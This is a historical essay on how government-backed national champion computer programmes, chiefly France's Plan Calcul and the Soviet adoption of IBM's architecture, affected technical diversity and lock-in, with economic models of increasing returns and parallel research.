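# National champion computing programmes and their effect on technical direction

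## Computers, compatibility and the meaning of lock-in

Between the 1960s and the 1990s the governments of France, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan tried to build computer industries that could compete with the American company IBM. They used public money, government orders and, in the Soviet case, direct command over factories and institutes. Much of the support went to national champions, which are firms or institutes that a government chooses and supports as the country's main producer in a field. France set one up under its Plan Calcul of 1966, and Britain helped its largest makers merge into ICL in 1968. The Soviet Union and its allies chose IBM's design and built their own versions of it. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) supported several rival manufacturers through the 1970s and then, in 1982, began a single long research project, the Fifth Generation.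 Since 2023 many governments have started national AI programmes, which create or support AI models, computing centres or laboratories under national control. These governments must also decide whether to back one producer or several.

A government that picks a producer usually picks a technical direction along with it, which can cause two kinds of harm, narrowing and lock-in. Narrowing is a fall in research diversity, the number of distinct technical approaches with enough money and staff to succeed or fail on their merits. Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology costs so much that users stay with it even when a better one exists. Poor sales are a separate matter, because how well a machine sells, even over decades, may not reflect how well it is designed.

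### One architecture, many machines

A computer works through a list of instructions, each a pattern of bits that stands for a small operation, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A machine's architecture is its set of instructions, its data formats and its addressing (the way a program refers to places in memory). Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, used the word for the system as the programmer sees it, as distinct from its circuits and data paths. Two machines with the same architecture are compatible, meaning that each can run programs written for the other unchanged, however different their electronics.

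Compatibility depends a good deal on design choices that look dull. IBM's designers, for instance, had to decide how many bits to use for a letter or a digit. Several older machines used six for both. The designers chose eight for a letter and four for a decimal digit, mainly because numbers appear more than twice as often as text in business records, and two digits fit exactly into the space of one letter. A program written for six-bit characters cannot correctly interpret a file in the new format.

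Before 1964, IBM's own computers did not share an architecture. Evans (2014), who ran the System/360 project, described in *The Genesis of the Mainframe* how one division handled systems that rented for up to $10,000 a month and another handled everything larger, each with its own laboratories. Amdahl and colleagues listed four separate families of IBM machines. Customers who outgrew one family, or wanted a scientific computer beside a commercial one, generally had to rewrite their programs.

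System/360, which IBM announced in April 1964, used one instruction set across six models, the fastest about fifty times as fast as the slowest. The smallest model moved data to and from memory 8 bits at a time and the largest 64, but both could run the same program at different speeds. Amdahl and colleagues set a strict test for compatibility, requiring that a valid program that runs on one configuration also run on any other with at least the same storage, devices and optional features, as long as its logic does not implicitly depend on timing. A customer could therefore start with a small machine and move to a larger one, or keep a small machine as a stand-by for a large one. IBM could offer much of the same supporting software across the range.

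The designers accepted from the start that the new architecture might have to be incompatible with IBM's existing products, and it was.

### What it costs to leave

IBM leased its early computers rather than selling them. The 701, its first large electronic machine, had a base rent of $17,000 a month, according to Evans. An unhappy customer could return a leased machine, but the customer's payroll and stock-control programs consisted of instructions that only one architecture could carry out, and its staff had spent years learning to write them.

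Notes of hearings in the Council of Europe's *European Computer Industry* (1970) describe one attempt to leave IBM, including an estimate of the extra cost. In 1968–69 the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) encouraged a European consortium, Eurodata, to bid for about $10 million of new computing equipment. The bid won a majority in ESRO's council early in 1970 but missed the two-thirds it needed, and the German delegation objected that the proposed machines were not compatible with IBM's. Eurodata then offered an IBM-compatible central processor, which ESRO also rejected. The estimated extra cost of the European system over four years, including leases and the rewriting of software, was about 20 per cent of the cost of the new installation. ESRO also doubted that the equipment would work reliably or that the consortium could meet its deadlines. Leaving IBM would therefore have cost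 more, but an extra fifth is hardly prohibitive, and the doubts about Eurodata as a supplier would have counted against it whatever architecture it offered.

Emulation lowers the cost of leaving a line of computers by making a new machine carry out an old one's instructions, in microcode or software, so that old programs still run. In five of the six original System/360 models, each instruction set off a series of smaller steps, called microcode, which the machine read from a permanent store. Engineers could add a second set of microcode that spelled out the steps for an older computer's instructions. IBM used this method to run programs for its popular 1401 on small System/360 models, which eased the move to a new line that was otherwise incompatible with the 1401. Software alone can do the same job, but more slowly, because every old instruction then takes several new ones. Either way,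 the old program gains little from the new machine beyond speed, so emulation mostly lets the owner put off rewriting or replacing it.

There are other ways to escape lock-in. A rival can build machines to the same architecture, as the American company RCA did with a range that Siemens sold in Germany. A customer can write programs in a language such as COBOL, which different makers' machines translate into their own instructions. The European Commission's *Community Policy for Data-Processing* (1975) proposed public money for portable software and conversion tools, arguing that cheaper conversion would help smaller makers enter the market.

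Lock-in also constrained IBM. According to the University of Auckland, the company had intended to replace System/360 with a completely different architecture, but the machine's success forced it to stay compatible, which gave the Amdahl Corporation an opportunity to sell IBM's customers a competing mainframe. Programs from 1964 could still run on IBM's z10 processors more than forty years later.

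### Why governments worried

By the end of 1973 IBM held 60 per cent of the European computer market, according to *Europe and the computer* (Segal, 1973). Honeywell, also American, held 10 per cent. ICL held about 7.5 per cent, as did Unidata, a grouping of French, Dutch and German makers. The European Commission estimated that about 90 per cent of the computers installed in Europe were based on American technology. Even machines built in Europe often were. The CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities* (1969) judged that most of the successful French production models were licensed versions of American designs. Britain was the exception among the larger markets. Tony Benn, then industry secretary, told Parliament in May 1975 that IBM had 38 per cent there and ICL 32 per cent, and he credited government support for the difference (Hansard, 1975).

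The Commission held that an industry this important had to be at least partly under European control. The manufacturers also warned the Council of Europe that IBM could make its rivals' equipment obsolete overnight by changing its own standards. By 1975 the Commission saw a similar danger in networks, where a single dominant company supplying all the software and equipment might lock customers in for many years.

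### Lock-in in numbers

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how a market can get stuck in this way, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the version economists usually cite. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, and each chooses whichever of two technologies is worth more at that moment and keeps it. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because use brings experience and improvements. Economists call this increasing returns.

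Suppose design A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for every machine already installed, and design B is worth 12 plus 0.1. Left alone, the first buyer takes B, everyone after does the same, and the better design wins. Now let the state order 30 of A before anyone else buys. The next buyer sees 13 for A against 12 for B and takes A, which makes A more attractive still to the buyer after that. B never gets started. Yet 100 users of B would each get 22, against 20 for 100 users of A. (Arthur fixed each buyer's payoff at the time of purchase. The comparison of 22 with 20 supposes that owners go on gaining as others join, as they do when they share programs.)

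Whether the state's order has a lasting effect depends on its size. B starts 2 ahead and each installed machine adds 0.1, so A needs a lead of more than 20 machines to overtake it. After an order of 15, the next buyer would compare 11.5 for A with 12 for B and choose B. The state's purchase would then be a small waste with no lasting effect on anyone else.

Timing matters even more. If a state immediately regrets its order of 30, it can bring the two designs level by paying the next ten buyers to take B, starting at 1.0 for the first and falling by 0.1 for each one after, for a total of 5.5. If it waits until there are 100 machines of type A, the gap is 8 and it must pay 80 buyers a total of 324. Arthur described policy in such a market as standing on a razor's edge, because a small subsidy to the excluded technology achieves nothing and a large one drives out the technology that was winning.

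Real buyers differ, and Arthur's main case has two kinds, each naturally preferring a different technology, who arrive in random order. The lead rises and falls at random until one technology is far enough ahead to attract even the buyers who naturally prefer the other. With equal numbers of each kind, and preferences of 2 in each direction, either technology is equally likely to take the market. A state order for just 10 units of A raises A's chances to about three in four. An order too small to decide the outcome in the simpler market can still change the odds substantially in this one, and a later observer would find it hard to prove that it had.

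Arthur did not include emulation, but it is easy to add to the arithmetic. If a B machine can run A's programs well enough to capture half the value of A's installed base, then after the state has bought its 30 machines, B is worth 12 plus 1.5, or 13.5, and the next buyer goes back to B. If 100 A machines were installed, the emulator would have to capture more than 80 per cent of that value.

Arthur's model leaves out the fact that companies own computer technologies and set their prices. It assumes that technologies are open to all and that nobody can discount them. A maker of B with cash reserves could cut its price for the first ten buyers and treat the loss as an investment. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out. A large installed base therefore doesn't prove lock-in. The evidence must also show that a better alternative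 existed and that the cost of switching kept people from it.

### Narrowing in numbers

Lock-in concerns users who already have a technology, whereas narrowing happens earlier, when nobody knows which design will turn out well. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, took up this earlier problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and published the argument as an article in 1961.

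His example was a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) went back over the figures in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which then needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once and continuing with the better one reduces this to $88 million and 50.8 months. The "duplicate" prototype saves money as well as time because a second chance at a good design is worth more than the extra $10 million.

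Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype at a time, with the Air Force starting another only if the first disappointed. Allowing up to three tries in sequence lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million, less than with any number of parallel prototypes, but lengthens the time to 65.7 months. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to save time, and is worth the extra money when delay is expensive. Nelson's own conditions for parallel work were that the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and a prototype is cheap compared with the complete system.

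Technical prospects can be very uncertain. When the United States set out to make material for an atomic bomb, it began with five methods, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but within a year it had been dropped from the list of production plants. A government that backed only one method that winter might easily have chosen the centrifuge.

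In the simplest version of the argument, each attempt either succeeds or fails. If five independent attempts each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 67 per cent. Merging them into a single programme is better only if concentration raises that programme's chance from 20 per cent to more than 67 per cent, which is a large improvement to expect from a merger.

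The 67 per cent chance of at least one success depends on the five teams being independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same new type of circuit, which has an even chance of working, and that each team's overall chance is still 20 per cent. Each team then has a 40 per cent chance if the circuit works and none if it doesn't, and the chance of at least one success falls to 46 per cent. If the circuit has only a one-in-four chance of working, the figure is 25 per cent, scarcely better than a single team's. A count of firms or laboratories can therefore badly overstate research diversity when they all depend on the same idea.

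### The case for concentration

Splitting a budget five ways also reduces each team's chance of success. If a fifth of the money gives each of five independent attempts a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 23 per cent, less than the 25 per cent chance of a single well-funded programme. Supporters of national champions believed, with some reason, that computer development worked this way.

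Designing an architecture and writing its basic software costs about the same whether the maker sells a hundred machines or ten thousand, so the cost per machine falls steeply as sales rise. Representatives of Honeywell-Bull, the French maker by then under American control, told the Council of Europe's hearings that a computer company needed about 10 per cent of the world market to make a profit. According to Segal, ICL and Unidata together had 6 per cent in 1973. The Commission observed in 1975 that the need for high sales had already driven three large American companies, RCA, General Electric and Xerox, out of the computer business.

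Siemens representatives disagreed, telling the same hearings that survival against IBM depended less on size than on detailed service to customers the company knew well. The consultant who wrote up the notes suggested that the two views were compatible, because a small specialist can live off familiar customers and a giant can spread its costs, while a firm in between has to pay for an international sales and maintenance force before it has the sales to support one. If that is right, the worst policy is to create a medium-sized champion.

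Compatibility is another argument for concentration. A country with five incompatible designs must write each useful program five times, or do without. This is a strong reason to have one architecture but a much weaker one to have one manufacturer, since several firms can build to a shared design and compete on price and speed. In its 1975 standards policy, the Commission tried to get the benefits of scale this way while keeping a variety of suppliers.

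Narrowing and lock-in do not always occur together, and a remedy for one may not affect the other. A government can fund a single research project and close it when it fails, without locking in any users. Conversely, a dozen makers may compete fiercely while all their customers depend on the same architecture.

### Four questions for each case

To tell these possibilities apart in a particular country, one needs answers to four questions.

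1. What alternatives existed when the state chose? An alternative here means a design with engineers and money behind it, and preferably a working machine. A proposal on paper is weaker evidence that the country gave anything up.
2. Which of them did the state's choice end? Some designs die because a ministry withdraws the money or merges the firm. Others were already failing, and some carry on in a university, in a rival company or abroad.
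3. What did it cost to change course later? The relevant costs are rewriting programs, retraining staff and replacing equipment, less whatever emulation or portable software could save. If a country changed direction quickly and cheaply, it was not locked in, however few approaches it had.
4. What else could explain the outcome? IBM's size, a small home market, poor components, late delivery and bad management could each sink a computer maker that had chosen its architecture well. It helps to find a firm or country that faced the same conditions without the same state choice, and to see whether it did any better.

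## France's Plan Calcul and its computer makers, 1964–1982

France already had a computer maker of international size when its government began to consider a computer policy. The Compagnie des Machines Bull started with punched-card equipment and overtook IBM in the French market in 1948, according to its own published history. In the mid-1950s its engineers began work on the Gamma 60, a large computer able to run several tasks at once. The machine was expensive to develop and reached the market late, and the company ran short of money.

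General Electric, the American electrical group, offered to buy a fifth of Bull's shares for a reported $40 million. The French government blocked the offer, and the finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called for "a purely French solution", according to Time's *France Gored Bull*. *Les périphériques, un objet central*, by the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn, traces officials' successive plans for a national solution. A planning commission had proposed national action on computers in 1962. The Ministry of Industry then proposed a scheme built around Bull and SEA, a much smaller firm known for inventive central processors, and was willing to let General Electric take a limited stake in Bull. Research officials replaced this with a plan for the electronics group CSF to lead, with SEA in a marginal role. In Mounier-Kuhn's account, the manoeuvring helped to wear Bull down. In May 1964 the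 government approved an agreement that gave General Electric control, and officials stopped counting Bull as part of any national solution.

General Electric soon dropped two Bull computers: the Gamma M40, which was already on sale, and the 140, a medium-sized business machine. Jean Bellec, a Bull engineer, recounts the 140's history in *Origin of the Level 64* (2005). It was the first system Bull's designers began under the new owner, and General Electric cancelled it at the end of 1966, shortly after announcing it. The 140 competed with the GE-400, an older design from the group's laboratory in Phoenix, and it was expensive to finish when Bull was short of money.

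These reasons were commercial, and other companies found the design worth using. The Czechoslovak firm Tesla bought a licence and built a few hundred machines. Many of Bull's engineers left for CII, which the French state was then setting up, and reused the 140's software design in CII's Iris 50 computer.

### The computer Washington would not sell

The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, designed the country's nuclear weapons and wanted the fastest computer then on sale, the CDC 6600 from the American company Control Data. In April 1964, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* had set out American opposition to independent nuclear forces. Late that year, Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered two computer sales to France. His *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* described the main issue as whether blocking them would slow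 the French weapons programme enough to justify interfering with ordinary trade. Rusk had not yet decided, but the United States went on to block the export of the 6600. An exchange of letters between the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, and the French finance minister, Michel Debré, then established that France could not import advanced computers for weapons design.

French officials had been proposing national action since 1962 and were already using the name "Plan Calcul" in 1964, so the dates only partly support the many accounts that treat this refusal as the plan's origin. The embargo gave officials a much stronger argument for something they already wanted to do.

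The American export restriction applied only to weapons work, and by 1970 the CDC 6600 was among the large machines that France imported. The restriction was still in place in 1975, when two American officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the French had ordered a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, for weapons design. The departments handling the export licence were reluctant to approve it because of the 1964 policy. The following year Henry Kissinger advised President Ford to allow an exception. He argued in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that the French weapons programme was by then so advanced that a refusal would achieve little and might push the French into combining several smaller American computers they already owned.

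Ten years after the plan began, the weapons designers whose needs had been a major justification for it were still asking for an American machine. French officials had discussed building them a very large computer, called the P4, in 1966 and 1967, but CII never sold anything more powerful than its Iris 80.

### The merger that made CII

The government adopted the plan in July 1966. The plan created a delegate for computing who answered to the prime minister, a research institute called IRIA, and a national champion, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). CII merged SEA with CAE, a subsidiary of two large electrical groups, CSF and CGE. CAE had worked on systems for the French nuclear force and had bought much of its technology from American companies, notably TRW, according to Patstec, the French programme for preserving scientific and technical heritage.

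The state had real alternatives. *Plan Calcul* (Kuo, 2022), an article in *Business History Review*, draws on archives that include a February 1966 proposal from SEA, a series of competing plans from CITEC, the holding company behind CAE, and a note explaining why the government did not choose Bull-General Electric to lead. SEA was the only one of the three candidates that designed its own architectures. It had engineers, working machines and customers, including about a hundred for the CAB 500, a small scientific computer.

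CII built its catalogue on CAE's American designs and let SEA's designs lapse. This followed from the earlier plan, which in Mounier-Kuhn's judgement deliberately made French industry a follower. Merging CAE and SEA ended the only French line of original computers that neither General Electric nor an American licensor controlled.

It is much harder to say whether SEA could have done better on its own. It preferred to subcontract series production and had needed a partner, the meter maker Compagnie des Compteurs, to build its tape drives. Nothing in its record suggests that it could have paid for a full range of machines and their software. But its engineers continued their work inside CII. One SEA team formed the basis for CII's work on magnetic disks. Alice Recoque, who had helped design the CAB 500, led the design of the Mitra 15, a small computer that CII introduced in 1971. The Mitra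 line sold in the thousands, mostly for controlling factories, laboratories and communications equipment, and had the strongest claim of any CII product to be both French in design and a commercial success.

### What the state supplied

The main instrument of the Plan Calcul was an agreement, in force from 1967, in which the state guaranteed CII a volume of contracts. The state also paid for research and development, lent the company money, and steered ministries and public bodies towards its computers. In return, CII had to deliver a set programme of one military and four civilian products, on a timetable that Senator Michel Chauty thought took no account of the problems of rapid growth. Chauty's *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique* (1970), a report to the Senate on the 1971 budget, shows that the government asked for 217 million francs for computing, of which 133 million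 was for carrying out the Plan Calcul. The request also included 26 million for peripherals, 22 million for memories and components, 21 million for software and training, 11 million for research in industry and universities, and 3 million for small computers made by companies other than CII.

The figures for the industry at the start of 1970 put CII's position in proportion.

| Company in France | Employees | Turnover (million francs) | Approximate share of French market |
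|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 14,105 | 3,215 | over 50% |
| Bull-General Electric | 10,400 | 751 | 33% (with Honeywell) |
| CII | 4,858 | 375 | nearly 7% |
| Control Data | 450 | 125 | up to 2% |

CII's turnover per employee was about the same as Bull's and about a third of IBM's. The 133 million francs for 1971 was more than a third of CII's latest annual turnover.

Public customers could in principle have made up much of the difference. By value, ministries held 18 per cent of the computers installed in France and nationalised companies another 25 per cent. That demand influenced what CII built. According to Chauty, CII concentrated on medium and large computers because it had no sales network to reach small businesses and hoped for orders from government departments, which needed big machines.

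Kuo argues that the French government set out to create a normal industrial company and tried to avoid an arsenal system, in which the state pays for a product, directs its maker and buys the output, as it often does with weapons. Kuo finds that the state nevertheless became the programme's funder, entrepreneur and client.

The budget figures support the argument on funding, and the product choice supports it on direction, but the argument fits CII's customers less well. More than a third of the Iris 50s that CII had delivered or had on order by late 1970 were for export, and public bodies did not simply buy what the state wanted, as an arsenal's customers would. In 1968 the delegate's office was still dealing with the choice of computers for the Ministry of Equipment and for air-traffic control. The state told the public sector to favour French machines, yet in the mid-1970s only four of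 about twenty university computing centres had an Iris 80, according to the encyclopaedia article *Iris 80*. IRIA and some other research bodies also had one. National preference may have brought CII some extra customers, but most academic computing went to other makers.

Leasing made CII more dependent on outside funding. A computer took four or five years of rent to pay for itself, so a maker that leased out a machine might recover a quarter of its cost in the first year and had to finance the rest. The more machines it leased, the more it had to borrow. CII leased about 20 per cent of its output in 1970 and expected that to reach 60 or 70 per cent within a few years. Its rivals faced the same problem, but they had steady income from the many machines they already rented out. Chauty expected CII to need state support for a long time, and the government was preparing a second agreement to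 run until 1975.

### Machines from California and Paris

CII's first large computer, the 10070, was a renamed Sigma 7, which CII imported or built under licence from the Californian company Scientific Data Systems (SDS). The later Iris 80 had the same architecture, so it could run the 10070's programs. CII wrote its own operating system, Siris 7, for both machines, and an American customer had bought it by late 1970.

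The Iris 50 was a different design, aimed at business users and drawing on the software of the cancelled 140. According to Chauty, CII had minimised the reprogramming a customer needed to move from IBM's System/360 to an Iris 50. This was a sensible response to lock-in, because most of the customers a new company could hope to win already had IBM programs.

CII's two main lines of computers were incompatible. A customer who outgrew an Iris 50 could not simply move its programs to an Iris 80. CII was recreating the problem that IBM had solved with System/360. Mounier-Kuhn observes that the official account of the Plan Calcul written in 1974 used the word "range" for CII's computers throughout and never mentioned this incompatibility.

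How much of this output was technically French? Chauty's production figures allow a rough answer. Since 1968 CII had built or begun to build about 560 computers:

- 250 of the small 10010 and a related Iris model
- 140 of the 10020, also small
- 65 of the 10070
- 90 of the Iris 50
- 15 of the Iris 80

Chauty describes the small computers as products of American licences. Including the 10070 and the Iris 80, which shared the Sigma 7's architecture, about five machines in six followed an American design. The plan had created manufacturing, jobs and a good deal of software in France, but relatively little architectural variety. Demand is also in doubt. In the same figures, CII had delivered or taken orders for only 392 computers, and although some of the others may have been for its own use, it seems to have been building ahead of its sales.

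The Iris 80 was a capable computer. Several processors could share the work, and Chauty called that version the most powerful system yet designed in Europe. CII eventually delivered about a hundred, 27 of them with two processors. That was far too few to recover the cost of an operating system and a sales force, however good the hardware.

### Unidata, and a change of president

CII needed partners because it had only about 1 per cent of the world market, and both Chauty and Honeywell-Bull thought 10 per cent was necessary for a profit. After merger talks with Bull-General Electric failed, CII looked abroad. It held talks with the Soviet Union and formed a joint study company with Control Data and Britain's ICL, then joined Siemens and Philips in 1973 to form Unidata. The three companies agreed to divide among themselves the models of a single compatible range, which would replace CII's separate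 lines.

Unidata's architecture came from Siemens, which had been selling RCA's IBM-compatible range as the 4004. RCA left the computer business in 1971. CII had licensed its designs from SDS, which Xerox bought in 1969, and Xerox left the business in 1975. Both companies had chosen licences as the safe way into the market, and both ended up maintaining designs that their American owners had abandoned.

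The Unidata alliance operated for less than two years. In *Informatique non américaine*, Henri Boucher blames Philips, which he says wanted the benefit of the Unidata name more than it wanted to follow the common specifications. Boucher was a defence engineer who had helped to promote the Plan Calcul, so his verdict on a foreign partner needs some caution. He also names a political cause. Giscard d'Estaing became president in May 1974, and the new government was less attached to a project of de Gaulle's that kept losing money. CGE, one of CII's shareholders, disliked an alliance with Siemens, its rival in electrical and telephone equipment. In May 1975 the government approved a merger between CII and Honeywell-Bull. Honeywell, an American company, had acquired Bull in 1970 when it bought General Electric's computer business. *Time* reported the decision as the end of a chimera that France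 had pursued for nearly nine years.

After France abandoned the Unidata architecture in 1975, Siemens continued with it alone, under the names 7500 and 7700 and with the BS2000 operating system. According to Boucher, Siemens held a stable share of the market for company mainframes until microcomputers arrived, and in 1990 it still supplied a quarter of Germany's largest systems by value. The design was therefore good enough to support a business for at least fifteen more years. Siemens had advantages that CII lacked, however, including a very large parent company and German government aid, reportedly 1.6 billion marks between 1976 and 1980. It also imported its biggest computers from Fujitsu instead of designing them.

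### What the merger ended, and what outlasted it

The merged company, CII-Honeywell-Bull, inherited machines from CII, Bull, General Electric and Honeywell, and in 1976 it began a programme to consolidate them. It based its future products on Honeywell's large systems and the Level 64, later the DPS 7, rather than CII's mainframes, so Iris users had to plan for conversion. The Mitra went to a new minicomputer subsidiary of the electronics group Thomson.

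The Level 64 was largely a French design too. After General Electric cancelled the 140, Bull's managers gave some of the remaining engineers a study project, code-named Charlie, partly to stop them leaving. About twenty French engineers and a few Americans from Phoenix designed a line of medium-sized computers to compete with System/360. They adopted System/360's 32-bit registers (the small stores a processor uses for arithmetic) and added a scheme for dividing memory into protected segments, taken from Multics, a large American time-sharing system. General Electric made the study the basis for an international product line, and Georges Lepicard of Bull became its chief architect. Bellec describes years of reorganisation and rivalry between the French, Italian and American laboratories, but Honeywell brought the design to market. Bull was still selling its descendants in the early 2000s.

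The longest-lived French mainframe architecture came from the company that the state had ruled out as too American, while the designs of CII, the national champion, lasted about a decade. The comparison is a little unfair to CII, because Bull had more customers from the start and, after 1975, had Honeywell's money and sales network as well as French subsidies. Still, it is evidence against the idea that original French design required national control.

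It also shows how easily France could change direction. Replacing about a hundred Iris 80s and a few hundred smaller mainframes meant real conversion work for their owners, but with so few users to protect, the government could abandon an architecture by approving a merger. The Plan Calcul narrowed the range of French designs without locking the country into the ones it kept. Most French users who would have found it hard to switch were IBM's customers.

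François Mitterrand, a Socialist, was elected president in 1981, and the following year his government nationalised several of France's largest industrial groups, including CII-Honeywell-Bull. Honeywell kept a minority stake. The company took the name Groupe Bull, and the government placed other computer businesses under it, including the subsidiary that made the Mitra. France again had a single national champion, now under state ownership, eighteen years after the state had allowed Bull to pass into foreign control.

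### Peripherals, where the champion had rivals

The government also supported a favoured company in peripherals, the devices around a computer's processor, such as tape drives, disks, printers and screens. Thomson and the Compagnie des Compteurs set up this company, SPERAC, in October 1966 after failing to get a place in CII. The state promised SPERAC 81.5 million francs in subsidies between 1967 and 1971, plus 18 million in research contracts.

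But SPERAC never had a monopoly on peripherals. Mounier-Kuhn gives three reasons. Officials thought peripherals less important than processors, so they cared less about controlling them. CII insisted on its freedom to choose suppliers. And the Ministry of the Armed Forces refused to give SPERAC preference, because it was already paying two other companies, SAGEM and SINTRA, to develop similar equipment.

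SPERAC did badly almost at once. Two of its tape drives were obsolete by early 1967. Its screens ran a year late, its removable disk unit had repeated technical problems, and much of its equipment was imported or made under foreign licence. Its two parent companies withheld some of their own manufacturing and research from it. People in the trade also saw its connection with the Plan Calcul as a commercial handicap. In 1968 its activity was half what the plan had forecast. When CII began making its own disks that year, SPERAC appealed to Robert Galley, the delegate for computing, who sided with CII on the ground that SPERAC had done no work in the area. In April 1970 CII absorbed what was left. Mounier-Kuhn puts the cost to taxpayers at 50 million francs.

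The failure did little damage outside SPERAC because its customers could buy from other suppliers. CII bought disks from Control Data, then built an improved version under licence, and by the mid-1970s was making high-quality disks based on its own research. The all-digital screen SINTRA developed for the air-defence system was smaller than Thomson's. The competition pushed Thomson to improve its own screen until it regained the lead, and it eventually bought SINTRA. SAGEM made rugged military disks, and Benson did well in plotters.

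Public money supported much of this variety, through ministry tenders and CII's orders. The state was involved in both industries, but in peripherals it acted as several customers with different requirements, while in computers it acted mainly as one company's sponsor. Competition was also easier to sustain in peripherals, because a new company could design a printer without writing an operating system and persuading customers to convert their programs. Mounier-Kuhn thinks the concentration of the early 1980s, when Bull absorbed part of the peripherals business, was a poor fit for such a fast-changing industry. Bull gradually stopped developing its own peripherals.

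### Cyclades and Transpac

The state paid for two rival network designs. One was Cyclades, which IRIA backed from 1972. The engineer Louis Pouzin led this project to link computers of different makes in French research centres, and CII's Mitra 15s served as the switches that directed traffic between them. IRIA was a small part of the plan, with new spending for 1971 of 4.5 million francs on staff and running costs and 4 million on buildings and equipment. Its research ranged from automata theory to medical computing, and it also paid for the work in Marseille that led to Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules.

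The other design came from the PTT, the administration that ran the post and telephones and held a legal monopoly on public communications. By 1970 it was developing Caducée, a dedicated data network, and planning a later one, Hermès, to carry both telephone calls and data. Its engineers in Rennes then developed a network that became Transpac.

Both sides agreed on packet switching, in which a computer cuts a message into short packets and packets from many users take turns on the same line. This wastes less capacity than reserving a line for each pair of users. The two sides disagreed about what the network should do with a packet after accepting it.

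Cyclades used datagrams, a name for packets that travel independently:

1. The sending computer writes the full address of the destination on every packet, with a number showing its place in the message.
2. The nearest switch reads the address, passes the packet along the best line available and keeps no record of it.
3. Each later switch does the same. Packets from one message may take different routes, so some can arrive out of order or twice, and an overloaded switch may discard some.
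4. The receiving computer puts the packets in order, throws away duplicates and acknowledges the ones it has. The sender repeats any packet that it hears nothing about.

Transpac used virtual circuits, which work more like telephone calls:

1. The caller sends one request with the full address of the destination.
2. The network picks a route, and each switch along it makes a note, for example that channel 5 on one line continues as channel 9 on another.
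3. When the other end accepts, packets begin to flow. Each carries only a short channel number and follows the same route.
4. The switches check for errors, repeat damaged packets, slow down a sender that goes too fast and deliver everything in order.
5. One side ends the call, and the switches erase their notes.

Both designs had technical arguments in their favour. A datagram network can use simple switches, and if one fails, packets take another route and the only effect may be a delay. If a switch on a virtual circuit fails, its record of the connection is lost and the users have to reconnect. Pouzin also argued that careful users would check their data from end to end regardless of the network's guarantees, so much of the checking inside the network was wasted.

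Datagrams, however, require more of the computers at the ends, and in the 1970s many customers had only simple terminals that could not reorder or resend packets. Each datagram must also carry a full address, which takes up room. Ten characters typed at a terminal become 13 bytes with the three-byte packet header of X.25, the standard that Transpac followed, and 50 bytes with the 40 bytes of basic headers used on the later Internet. A network that keeps a record of each call can also reserve capacity for it and bill for it, both of which mattered to a telephone administration.

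Transpac prevailed as much through authority as through engineering. The PTT owned the lines that Cyclades depended on. In 1976 the PTT and its counterparts in Britain, Canada and elsewhere secured international agreement on X.25, which gave manufacturers a single interface to build for. Cyclades had meanwhile lost its protectors, as Giscard's government had abolished the delegate's office in 1974. The government was putting its money into modernising the telephone system, and officials saw little reason to pay for a second network. Transpac opened in December 1978. The state ended its support for Cyclades around the same time, and the network shut down in 1981.

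Transpac was a commercial success by most measures. Its prices depended mostly on the amount of data sent rather than the distance, which attracted business customers all over the country. In the 1980s it carried the traffic of Minitel, the terminal that the PTT gave free to millions of telephone subscribers, and it stayed in service until 2012. The decision against Cyclades gave France a working national network before most countries had one, but it also ended French work on datagrams just as researchers in the United States were putting the idea to wider use.

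Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who designed the Internet's basic protocols, had been following Pouzin's Cyclades network closely and thanked him for comments in their 1974 paper on linking networks. Gérard Le Lann, from Pouzin's group, worked with Cerf at Stanford during the design. Cerf later credited the French group with the sliding window, which lets a sender transmit several packets before waiting for an acknowledgement. If an acknowledgement takes a fifth of a second to arrive, a computer that waits for each one can send only five packets a second, while a computer with a window of eight can send forty. Cerf also adopted "catenet", Pouzin's word for a network of networks.

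The most important feature the Internet shared with Cyclades was the division of labour between the switches and the computers at the ends. The switches forward datagrams with few guarantees, and the computers put messages back together. The design was not solely French. Donald Davies's group in Britain had studied datagrams before Pouzin, and the Americans had their own reason to expect lost packets because they wanted to include radio and satellite links. But Cyclades had shown with real computers that the arrangement worked, and the American military research agency that paid Cerf and Kahn was outside the PTT's control.

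## The Soviet turn to IBM's design, 1965–1991

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had many computer designs, but few programs written for one could run on another. Twenty-six institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their components, and more than thirty plants were producing them, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, an engineer from Minsk who later became chief designer of the computers that replaced many of these machines.

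Sergei Lebedev's Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering, in Moscow, had designed the BESM-6, which could carry out about a million operations a second. Until 1973 it was at least ten times as powerful as any other Soviet computer in series production, according to Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. A Moscow design bureau had developed the Vesna, another high-performance machine. The Minsk plant made hundreds of small and medium-sized computers. In Penza, south-east of Moscow, Bashir Rameev had designed the Ural-11, 14 and 16, which were similar enough to be almost a family but were not fully compatible.

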